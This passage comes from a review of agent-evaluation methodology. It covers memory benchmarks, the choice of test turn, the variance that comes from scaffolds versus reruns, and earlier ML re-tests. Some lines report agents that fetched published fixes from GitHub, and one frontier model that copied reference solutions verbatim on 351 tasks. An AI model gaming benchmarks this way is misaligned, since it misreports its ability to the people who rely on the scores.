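| Embedding search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Layered system (graph plus curated notes) | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |

The map beat the graph by 5.3 points at week 3 and lost to it by 12.0 at week 9. Spencer attributes this to the map throwing out old notes to stay within its limit. The map's accuracy on questions about the oldest material fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, but those questions are only a sixth of the test and account for about 5 points of the 17-point change in the gap. Most of the change came from the graph improving by 14.5 points, which the map's lost notes can't explain.

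Six users is also a small sample. The gap moved in the graph's favour for five of them and did not change for the sixth (p = 0.063). When a judge from another model family marked every answer again, the gap moved in the graph's favour for all six (p = 0.031, the lowest value this test can give with six users). In another comparison, at week 9, the layered system, which Spencer distributes as an open-source library, beat reading the full history under one judge and lost to it under the other.

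The position of a step in a task can matter in the same way. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through 40 shopping tasks, each a series of six purchases in which later ones may depend on earlier ones. It compared the memory systems Mem0 and Hindsight with an agent that had no memory. The table shows their gains in the judge's score, converted to a 100-point scale.

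| Purchase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | +1.8 | +10.0 | +4.7 | +10.0 | +5.6 | +9.8 |
| Hindsight | +2.5 | +13.7 | +2.6 | +13.8 | +1.1 | +2.7 |

Scoring only the last purchase would favor Mem0 by a wide margin, while scoring only the fourth would favor Hindsight. Over the whole task, Mem0 completed 31.6% of the purchases and Hindsight 31.1%. Mem0 had nothing to retrieve at the first purchase, so its 1.8-point gain there is noise. The later differences between the two systems may also be partly noise, since Waseem and colleagues tested each system's gains against the agent without memory, not against the other system. Every Hindsight run with GPT-5.5 also fell back on a simpler search at least once, and without those runs its gains at the second and fourth purchases are no longer significant.

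### A check that held

Sometimes the test turn makes little difference to the result. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had language models host the game. The host has to choose a secret word, keep it out of the chat and answer each guess consistently. A standard chat model discards its private reasoning after every reply, so it has nowhere private to keep the word.

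To test a host, the researchers copied the conversation at a chosen turn, the forking point. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. Using copies also keeps the test questions out of the live conversation, where they would become part of the history the model reads next.

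The main experiment forked games at turn 4. A follow-up repeated the test at turns 2, 4, 6 and 8 with three agents, all running GPT-OSS 120B. Across these turns, the plain chat model passed in 8% to 18% of games. An agent that kept all its past reasoning passed in 94% to 100%, and an agent that updated a short private note every turn passed in 96% to 98%.

Baldelli and colleagues describe the order of the three systems as stable. The plain model does stay last, by at least 76 points, but the ranges of the other two overlap, so this check isn't enough to tell which of them is better. The agent that kept its reasoning had scored only 82% at turn 4 in the main experiment, so repeating the test changed its score more than changing the turn did.

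The check also covers only one model and one game. The main experiment included a second task, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. On that task, GPT-OSS 120B passed 50% of the time with Mem0 and 54% when it kept its reasoning. A different forking point could more easily reverse a gap that small.

### A gain that did not carry over

Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, tested agents that search the web and write long reports. After each report, the agent received feedback on gaps in its research and wrote a new version. The scores below have a maximum of 100 and are averaged over 50 tasks.

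| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Change at turn 2 | Change at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.76 | 53.11 | 54.45 | +15.35 | +1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.77 | 56.19 | 51.22 | +11.42 | −4.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.20 | 65.35 | 69.36 | +8.15 | +4.01 |

A study that stopped at turn 2 would report that feedback adds 8 to 15 points. By turn 3, GPT-4.1 has lost over 40% of its gain and scores below GPT-4.1-mini, which it led by 3 points at turn 2. With 50 tasks, a 3-point gap between those two models could be noise, whichever one is ahead.

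However, a plausible cause of GPT-4.1's drop is that the agents rewrite the whole report every time, so they can lose good material while fixing something else. At turn 3, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of the sources it had cited and failed 23.6% of the criteria it had previously met. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% of its sources and failed 9.0% of the criteria it had previously met.

Sabharwal and colleagues also argue that a third turn helps mainly when the second report is poor. The tasks on which GPT-4.1 improved at turn 3 had averaged 44.7 at turn 2, and those on which it got worse had averaged 66.2. Part of this pattern would appear even if the third turn had no real effect, because an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one.

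### What happens after the first failure

When an agent builds on its own work, the tester also needs a rule for what happens after a failure. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 26 projects whose requirements change over 5 to 15 rounds. After each round, automatic tests check the new requirements and all the old ones that still apply.

Suppose an agent fails round 3 of a ten-round project. Under the benchmark's main rule, the run ends and rounds 3 to 10 score zero, so the agent gets 20%. Under the alternative rule, the test software installs a correct solution to all earlier rounds before each new one. If the agent can solve eight of the ten rounds from that starting point, it gets 80%. The main rule measures how long an agent can keep its own project working, while the alternative measures whether it can handle each request when the earlier work is correct.

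Shen and colleagues decided against letting the agent continue in its broken project, because a later failure could then come from either the new request or the earlier damage. But letting it continue would measure how well the agent recovers, which many users presumably care about.

| Agent | Stop at first failure, best of four attempts | Restore a correct state, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% |
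| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% |

Opus 4.6 ranks third when the run stops at the first failure, 10 points behind Opus 4.7, and first under the other rule. Its first place depends on about five of the 227 rounds, with one attempt at each.

The rule also affects how the pass rate changes over time. Averaged over 13 agents, the pass rate with stopping fell from 46.7% at round 1 to 21.3% at round 5 and 7.7% at round 10. With a restored state, it stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to flaws that build up in the agents' own projects.

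Stopping an agent at its first failed round is enough to make the pass rate fall over later rounds, because an agent that fails round 2 also scores zero on round 9 without attempting it. Between rounds 5 and 6, the pass rate fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%, so nearly nine in ten agents that passed round 5 of a project also passed round 6. These survivors are probably the stronger agents on the easier projects, but the steep curve still doesn't show that agents get steadily worse with each round.

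### When memory becomes cheaper

Cost depends on the turn too. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compared a memory system built on Mem0 with giving GPT-5-mini the full history. For N questions about the same history, the costs are

full context = first question + (N − 1) × later question

memory system = storing the history + N × question

For a history of about 100,000 tokens, full context is cheaper at first, but the memory system is cheaper by the tenth question. The first full-context question costs 2.65 cents, and later ones cost about 0.36 cents because the provider gives a 90% discount on text it has recently processed. The memory system costs about 4.4 cents for storage and 0.13 cents per question. After ten questions, the totals are 5.88 cents for full context and 5.68 for memory, and after 20, memory is 26% cheaper. Memory becomes cheaper at 13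 questions for a 30,000-token history and at 9 for 200,000 or 500,000 tokens.

These "turns" are questions about a fixed history, whereas a real assistant would keep adding to its memory. The result also depends on the discount. If every question were charged at full price, which may be closer to the case of someone who returns days later, the memory system would be cheaper from the second question on.

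On LongMemEval, GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of questions correctly with the full history and 49.0% with the memory system. The memory system becomes cheaper than the full history after about 10 questions when measured by total cost, but only after about 37 when measured by cost per correct answer.

*Convomem Benchmark* (2025) suggests a similar trade-off over a longer period. Full context was more accurate than retrieval-based memory for histories of up to about 150 conversations. Beyond about 300, retrieval became the practical choice despite its lower accuracy.

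### Choosing the turn after seeing the results

Picking a favourable turn resembles optional stopping, in which an experimenter checks the data as they come in and stops once the result is significant. A team that extends a conversation until its memory system pulls ahead, then reports the result at that turn, does much the same thing. It benefits from chance in the same way as a team that picks the best of several results.

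Choosing a test turn differs from stopping an experiment early because a memory system's true effect can change from turn to turn. In an ordinary experiment, the true effect is the same at every check, so the danger is mistaking noise for an effect, and a stricter significance threshold at each check can correct for that. In the invented example, the true effect is −14 points at turn 5 and +21 at turn 40, so no threshold would stop the team from choosing its conclusion. The remedy is easier, though, because a team that has scored several turns already has the other results and only needs to publish them, whereas an experimenter who stops early never collects the remaining data.

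A benchmark's designers can also fix the test point. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets places in each series of tasks for learning, for evaluation and for control tasks that check for shortcuts. The agent starts every task with an empty context, so it can carry over only what it has stored. The researchers run the evaluation tasks once with access to the stored material and once without. The agent Hermes, running the model GLM-5.1, averaged 0.71 with access and 0.52 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fixing the places in advance prevents anyone from moving the test point afterwards, but a series has only about eight tasks on average, so the results give little evidence about how well the stored material would serve an agent after hundreds of tasks.

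## Does a new scaffold move the score more than a rerun does?

A memory system is one part of a scaffold, and researchers have also swapped whole scaffolds while keeping the model the same. Most of them tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from real open-source projects. To solve a task, the agent must edit the project's code so that it passes automated tests.

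In public results, one model can gain or lose more than 20 points when its scaffold changes. These results seem to conflict with *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which found that switching a coding agent's scaffold changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same scaffold.

### Same model, very different scores

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can credit an agent's score to its model unless the tester discloses the scaffold, and they support this with cases in which the model stayed the same. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The table shows four of Zhang and colleagues' cases and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the nine Terminal-Bench entries.

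| Model | Benchmark | Lower score (scaffold) | Higher score (scaffold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) |
| GPT-5 Medium | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (xAI's own) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
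| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 79.8% (ForgeCode) |

These gaps are large compared with the differences between models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the SEAL scaffold. Moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code raised its score by nearly twice that. Luck is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap on Terminal-Bench, since the error margins on those entries are mostly 2 or 3 points.

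It's harder to say what caused the gaps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, and that the scaffolds differ in many ways at once. A company entering a leaderboard may also have tuned its scaffold on the benchmark. Claude Code has the higher score in one row of the table and the lower score in another, so it's hard to call it good or bad in general.

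### Locked scaffolds and variance decomposition

According to Zhang and colleagues, a fair comparison of models must either use one fixed scaffold for all of them or vary both models and scaffolds in a grid. The grid needs at least two models and two scaffolds, with the same tasks, computing environment, scoring script and stopping rules throughout. In both cases, they want the tester to publish a "harness card" that covers details such as the tools, step and time limits, rules for compressing history, and error handling.

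The grid makes it possible to split up the variation in scores. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in scaffold H, then

HV(M) = variance of B(M, H) across scaffolds

MV(H) = variance of B(M, H) across models

and the total splits exactly into

total variance = model + scaffold + interaction

The interaction part is large when a scaffold helps some models more than others. Zhang and colleagues' central claim is that for long tasks and comparable frontier models, HV is often at least as large as MV.

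One experiment tested three scaffolds with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history in the prompt and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold compresses the history and retries failed calls. The full scaffold also checks its own work and can return to an earlier state.

| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | MV |
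|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 4.22 |
| HV | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

GLM-5.1 averages 58.2%, and its three scores are 5.7 points below, 1.7 points below and 7.3 points above that average. The mean of the squared distances is 29.56. HV averages 18.48 across the models, which is 7.8 times the average MV of 2.37.

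That ratio depends heavily on the choice of models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues picked models that scored between 44.6 and 45.4 on a coding leaderboard, which keeps MV small. They also included a stripped-down scaffold, which makes HV large. Moving from the improved scaffold to the full one raised the score by 9 points for GLM-5.1 but only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.

They also report that the order of two models flipped in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those flips depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts.

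The two runs of each combination never differ by more than one point. Judging by the rerun noise other researchers found on SWE-bench Verified, two runs of 100 tasks should typically differ by about 2 to 5 points, and the paper does not explain why its runs agree so closely. Noise of the usual size would not erase the 10-point average difference between the minimal and full scaffolds, but it could easily reorder the three models.

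### How much do identical runs differ?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran three open models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

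Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, although in theory it makes a model repeat itself exactly. The software that serves models rounds numbers and groups requests in ways that can change a word, and the agent's later steps then depend on that word.

In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The "Let me search" run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The "Let me check" run searched the whole directory and solved the task.

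Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for how many runs each agent needs, if the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 0.05 level:

runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

With a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, so a 1-point gain takes 36. With one run per agent, the smallest gain a tester could reliably detect is about 6 points.

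The formula, like the margins in the Mem0 paper, accounts only for noise between runs on the same tasks, so even 36 runs would not show whether a gain carries over to other projects.

### A rerun as the yardstick

Liu and Han set out to learn whether swapping scaffolds does more than this noise does. They used three scaffolds as their developers ship them:

- Claude Code, Anthropic's product, which sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step.
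- OpenCode, an open-source product, which sends about 7,000.
- mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and sends about 800.

They ran seven models, from small Qwen models to Claude Opus 5.5, in all three scaffolds. They also reran every model with nothing changed, five of them in all three scaffolds. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and were split into a hard set of 45, which human annotators expected to take over an hour, and a large set of 447 others, 445 of which could be scored.

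They counted how many tasks passed in one run and failed in another. On the hard set, at the median, rerunning the agent changed 13% of outcomes, switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Agents also edited nearly the same files after a scaffold switch as after a rerun.

A new scaffold can change as many outcomes as a rerun does and still perform better or worse than the old one. If a rerun changes the outcomes of 13 tasks in 100, about half will change from fail to pass and the rest from pass to fail. A scaffold with a real 5-point advantage might also change 13 outcomes, turning nine failures into passes and four passes into failures. Pass rates are therefore better evidence. The pass rates on the large set, where a single pair of runs can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, were as follows.

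| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

When a cell has two numbers, they are the scores from a run and its rerun. Four models and three pairs of scaffolds give twelve differences. For eight of them, the 90% interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent are very different scaffolds, but averaged over the four models, their scores differ by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

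Liu and Han first planned to call two scaffolds equivalent if their scores were within 10 points of each other, then tightened the limit to 5 after running the large set. Changing a criterion after seeing data is usually suspicious, but this change made their claim of equivalence harder to support.

In the first run in the DeepSeek column, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant even after correcting for testing three pairs (p = 0.024). Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had done only the second run could have published its gap as a real effect.

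### Where the scaffold did matter

The four differences that Liu and Han could not show to be within 5 points all involve OpenCode with one of the Qwen models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. A limit on the length of a single response seems to be part of the cause. When a response hit its limit, Claude Code told the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, 33 of them in failure. On the tasks where no scaffold hit a limit, OpenCode's deficit was about half as large.

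With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. That lead of 14 percentage points nearly disappeared on the large set. A tester would have ranked OpenCode first using DeepSeek on the hard set, but last using Qwen3.8-27B.

Liu and Han also tried to repair OpenCode by adding Claude Code's instruction to continue. They tested the repair on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed with a cut-off response or no change to the code. The repaired version passed 63.4% of its attempts, but the unrepaired version passed 58.5% when they reran it on the same tasks. The repair's measured gain was therefore 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Without the rerun, the gain would have appeared to be about 63 points, because all 41 tasks had failed in the original run. Chen and colleagues avoided the same kind of false gain by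 rerunning their baseline on the tasks it had usually failed.

The clearest differences were in cost. The table gives the average cost per attempt for four of the combinations.

| Model and task set | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Most expensive ÷ cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 1.81 yuan | 0.97 yuan | 0.56 yuan | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | 2.86 yuan | 4.13 yuan | 2.41 yuan | 1.7 |
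| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, large | 0.143 yuan | 0.148 yuan | 0.147 yuan | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

A scaffold's cost depends on the fixed text it sends with every step, how much history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes, so a light scaffold can cost more than a heavy one. With an earlier DeepSeek model, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of the three scaffolds. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about three times as much per solved task as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

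### Two other coding benchmarks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) corrected or removed faulty tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then tested three open models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a scaffold called Pi. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3. The weakest model, Inkling, scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. Kimi K3's token use varied more than its accuracy. It used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

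They also split the variance in whether individual attempts passed or failed. The task explained 32% of it, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.4%. The other 65% was unexplained. Each pair of model and scaffold attempted each task only once, so that remainder mixes luck with any tendency of a scaffold to suit particular tasks.

Share of variance is a misleading scale for judging a scaffold, because even a share of 0.3% can reflect a difference most developers would care about. If one scaffold passed 52.5% of tasks and another 47.5%, the choice of scaffold would explain only 0.25% of the variance in outcomes, because each task is either passed or failed. In the data behind the 0.3% figure, the model's share is 2.7%, which corresponds to a gap of 8.5 points between the best and worst models. The high scores are a second limitation, because a scaffold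 can add little to a model that already solves 96% of tasks.

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models score higher in their own companies' scaffolds. It used 53 tasks on software that runs AI models for users, with three runs of each combination of model and scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both averaged 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code.

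The 5.7-point loss in Claude Code is 9 fewer solved attempts out of 159. If reruns change outcomes as often here as on Liu and Han's hard set, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 points, so the loss is borderline. Neither model gained anything from its maker's scaffold, and Williams and colleagues note that the developers of another benchmark, DeepSWE, reported the same.

### The models and scaffolds in the comparison

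The studies disagree partly because they compare different sets of models. The table puts three of the studies on the same scale, using their published average scores (from the large set for Liu and Han). The shares are fractions of the variation between average scores and exclude variation between individual tasks.

| Study | Best model minus worst | Best scaffold minus worst | Model's share | Scaffold's share | Interaction |
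|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.8 points | 10.0 points | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Dan and colleagues | 8.5 points | 3.0 points | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Liu and Han | 24.8 points | 3.2 points | 94% | 2% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the scaffold accounts for almost all of the variation in scores, but they chose three closely matched models. Liu and Han used models that solve between 69% and 94% of the tasks, so the model accounts for almost all of the variation in their results. The scaffold's share depends on which models are tested, so by itself it is a poor measure of how much scaffolds matter. The gap between scaffolds in points is a better measure, though it still differs by a factor of three between the two studies.

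The sets of scaffolds differ too. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are all mature coding tools. Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold is a baseline deliberately built without useful features, and HAL Generalist is a general-purpose scaffold. The evidence fits the view that a competent coding scaffold scores much higher than a crude or general one, while competent coding scaffolds score about the same as one another. The Terminal-Bench list does not fit this view well, because Claude Code came last there.

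*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) extended the comparison beyond coding, running five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model explained 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold 12%, their interaction 12%, and differences between runs 18%. The scaffold mattered most on questions about long patient histories, the tasks most like the memory benchmarks, where it explained 25% and the interaction another 15%.

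On those questions about patient histories, HV was 0.64 times MV with all five models, but 1.45 times MV with only the three models in their main table. By dropping two models, a tester could reverse the conclusion that the model matters more than the scaffold.

### Broken connections, internet access and limits

A scaffold also needs an adapter, the code that connects it to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite Claw-SWE-bench, which compared five scaffolds using the same model and found a 27.4-point spread. One of them scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point difference is twice the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, so a poor adapter could make a good scaffold look bad. Zep raised the same problem about the way Mem0's team connected Zep's memory system.

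Smaller faults of this kind turned up even in careful studies. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it runs, which fails without internet access, so Liu and Han installed it in advance. Without this step, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with one model on the hard set. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of their test environments before Pi and OpenCode would install.

Internet access can also produce large gaps. Before Liu and Han blocked it, their agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts they checked. Agents passed 96% of the time when they fetched the fix and 71% of the time when they never used the network. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that copied reference solutions word for word on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold with good web tools could therefore beat one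 without them by finding the answers online, although no one has shown that this explains any particular gap on a leaderboard.

Several of the largest effects come from attempts that end too early. In Wang and colleagues' tests of clinical calculation and patient histories, scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent gave any answer. On the questions that every scaffold answered, scores were within 2 to 6 points of each other in eight of ten cases, while answer rates differed by as much as 54 points. With Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold, agents often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps or lost track of earlier findings.

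But some runs that hit a limit would have failed anyway. With Qwen3.8-27B on the hard set, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context on 11 of 45 tasks. The other scaffolds solved only 3 of those 11, so the model would probably have failed most of them without the limit.

### Scaffolds that suit one model

Model strength explains some of the disagreement. The choice of scaffold made a large difference for only one of Dan and colleagues' three models, Inkling, which was the weakest. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the hard set when Liu and Han removed its editing tools, removed its command line or used a year-old version of Claude Code. A strong model may work around a poor scaffold. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which were strong for their time, show some of the widest gaps between scaffolds in the public results.

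The interaction between model and scaffold accounts for more. Bjarnason and colleagues' data give a clear example, which noise can't explain because every cell has ten runs. They used nano-agent, their own minimal scaffold, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. The scores below are from runs at each model's recommended temperature.

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% |
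| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

R2E-Gym scores 7.5 points higher than nano-agent with Qwen3-32B and 28.6 points lower with Devstral-2. Part of the reason may be that R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per task and nano-agent allowed 500. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained in R2E-Gym, gained less from running there than the original model did. Other models depend more on the scaffold they were trained in. Liu and Han cite work in which such models lost up to 29 points when moved to another scaffold.

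Changing a single model setting can affect the score differently depending on the scaffold. When Liu and Han switched off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before answering, its score on the hard set fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other scaffolds. They also cite a preregistered comparison on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, that found a significant interaction between model and scaffold. Because of such interactions, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) treat performance as a property of the model and scaffold together in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design.

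Interaction between models and scaffolds also makes testing expensive, because a tester has to try several models as well as several runs. By Bjarnason and colleagues' formula, detecting 2-point differences in a grid of three models and three scaffolds takes nine runs of each combination. That is 81 runs of SWE-bench Verified, or 40,500 attempts. At 40 cents each, roughly what Claude Opus 5.5 cost on Liu and Han's hard set, they would cost about $16,000. Liu and Han ask only for one rerun beside every reported difference and the name of the model that produced it. The rerun doubles the cost of a single-run comparison, and it would have been enough to expose the 3.4-point gap in their own second run.

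## Do reported gains survive a re-test?

In a re-test, researchers rebuild the whole comparison rather than just rerun it, and they usually give the older method a fair chance too. Machine-learning researchers were re-testing published gains years before anyone built agents from language models. Four of these studies, from 2017 to 2020, found problems that later appeared in agent papers.

### Four re-tests before agents

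In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in a training run. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing the groups gave p = 0.0016.

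Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some are bound to look lopsided, so this example shows how far apart two averages can be and is probably not the usual case. But five runs was a lot at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a follow-up on how many runs such tests need, points out that every paper Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Henderson and colleagues also compared three public versions of TRPO's code with the same settings, which scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the cheetah task. The choice of task mattered as much. Of four algorithms, DDPG ranked first and TRPO last on the cheetah task, but the order of all four reversed on a one-legged hopping robot. The gap between first and last was well outside the error margins on both tasks.

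*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) re-tested the LSTM, a 1997 design for networks that read text one word at a time. Two newer designs, RHN and NAS, had better published results. The researchers tuned all three with the same automatic tuner, which tried well over a thousand combinations of settings. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on a standard set of news text for models of roughly equal size.

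| Design | Earlier published score | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first when re-tested. It improved by 10.7 points, while RHN improved by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues think RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it hard, which they call "nearly unavoidable" while developing a model. They concede that their setup might favour LSTMs. On a third text dataset, the LSTM and RHN were practically tied.

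Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for recommending items such as products or articles to users. They could reproduce the results of only seven. They compared those seven, using the settings reported as best in the original papers, with simple older methods tuned with 35 trials each. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

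One of the six, CMN, had beaten every baseline in its own paper. On the Epinions dataset, it put the right item among its top five suggestions 42.0% of the time. Recommending the most popular items to everyone did so 54.3% of the time, but the CMN paper did not include that baseline. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. The methods that nobody could reproduce remain untested, so they may be better or worse.

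Metric learning trains a network to place pictures of the same thing close together. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared 13 training rules published between 2006 and 2019. Many papers had reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the oldest rule, the contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for each rule, tuned each for 50 rounds without looking at the test set, and averaged ten final runs. On pictures of birds, the contrastive loss found a matching nearest neighbour 68.1% of the time, more than any newer rule. It trailed the best newer rule by 3.7 percentage points on cars and 3.1 on products.

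The old rule had looked so bad partly because a 2016 paper's code used only a small part of the information in each batch of pictures. Later papers copied its low scores instead of running the baseline themselves. Another widely cited paper used a stronger network than its competitors, one that started 7.6 points ahead on the bird dataset before any metric learning.

In the last three fields, the new method used settings its inventors had worked on for months, while the old one had default settings or a score copied from an earlier paper. Memory papers create the same imbalance when they reuse another team's verbatim retrieval baseline. With equal treatment, the best newer image rules still kept a gain of 3 or 4 points on two of three datasets, a real improvement but a small fraction of what the papers had claimed.

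### Complex agents against plain retrying

An agent can also beat its baseline simply by calling the model more often. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Agents That Matter* by re-evaluating three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. LDB debugs its code when a test fails, Reflexion writes down why an attempt went wrong before trying again, and LATS explores several solutions.

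They compared these with three baselines that have no planning or reflection:

- Retry asks the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests supplied with the problem.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature each time, so the attempts differ more.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Over five runs of each method, warming was about as accurate as the best agent, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation cost less than half as much as a version of LDB built on GPT-3.5 and was more accurate. The simple methods did as well or better on a smaller budget, a harder test for them than equal spending would have been.

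Kapoor and colleagues argue that higher accuracy alone does not establish progress, because retrying raises accuracy without any new idea. Their most extreme example is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million.

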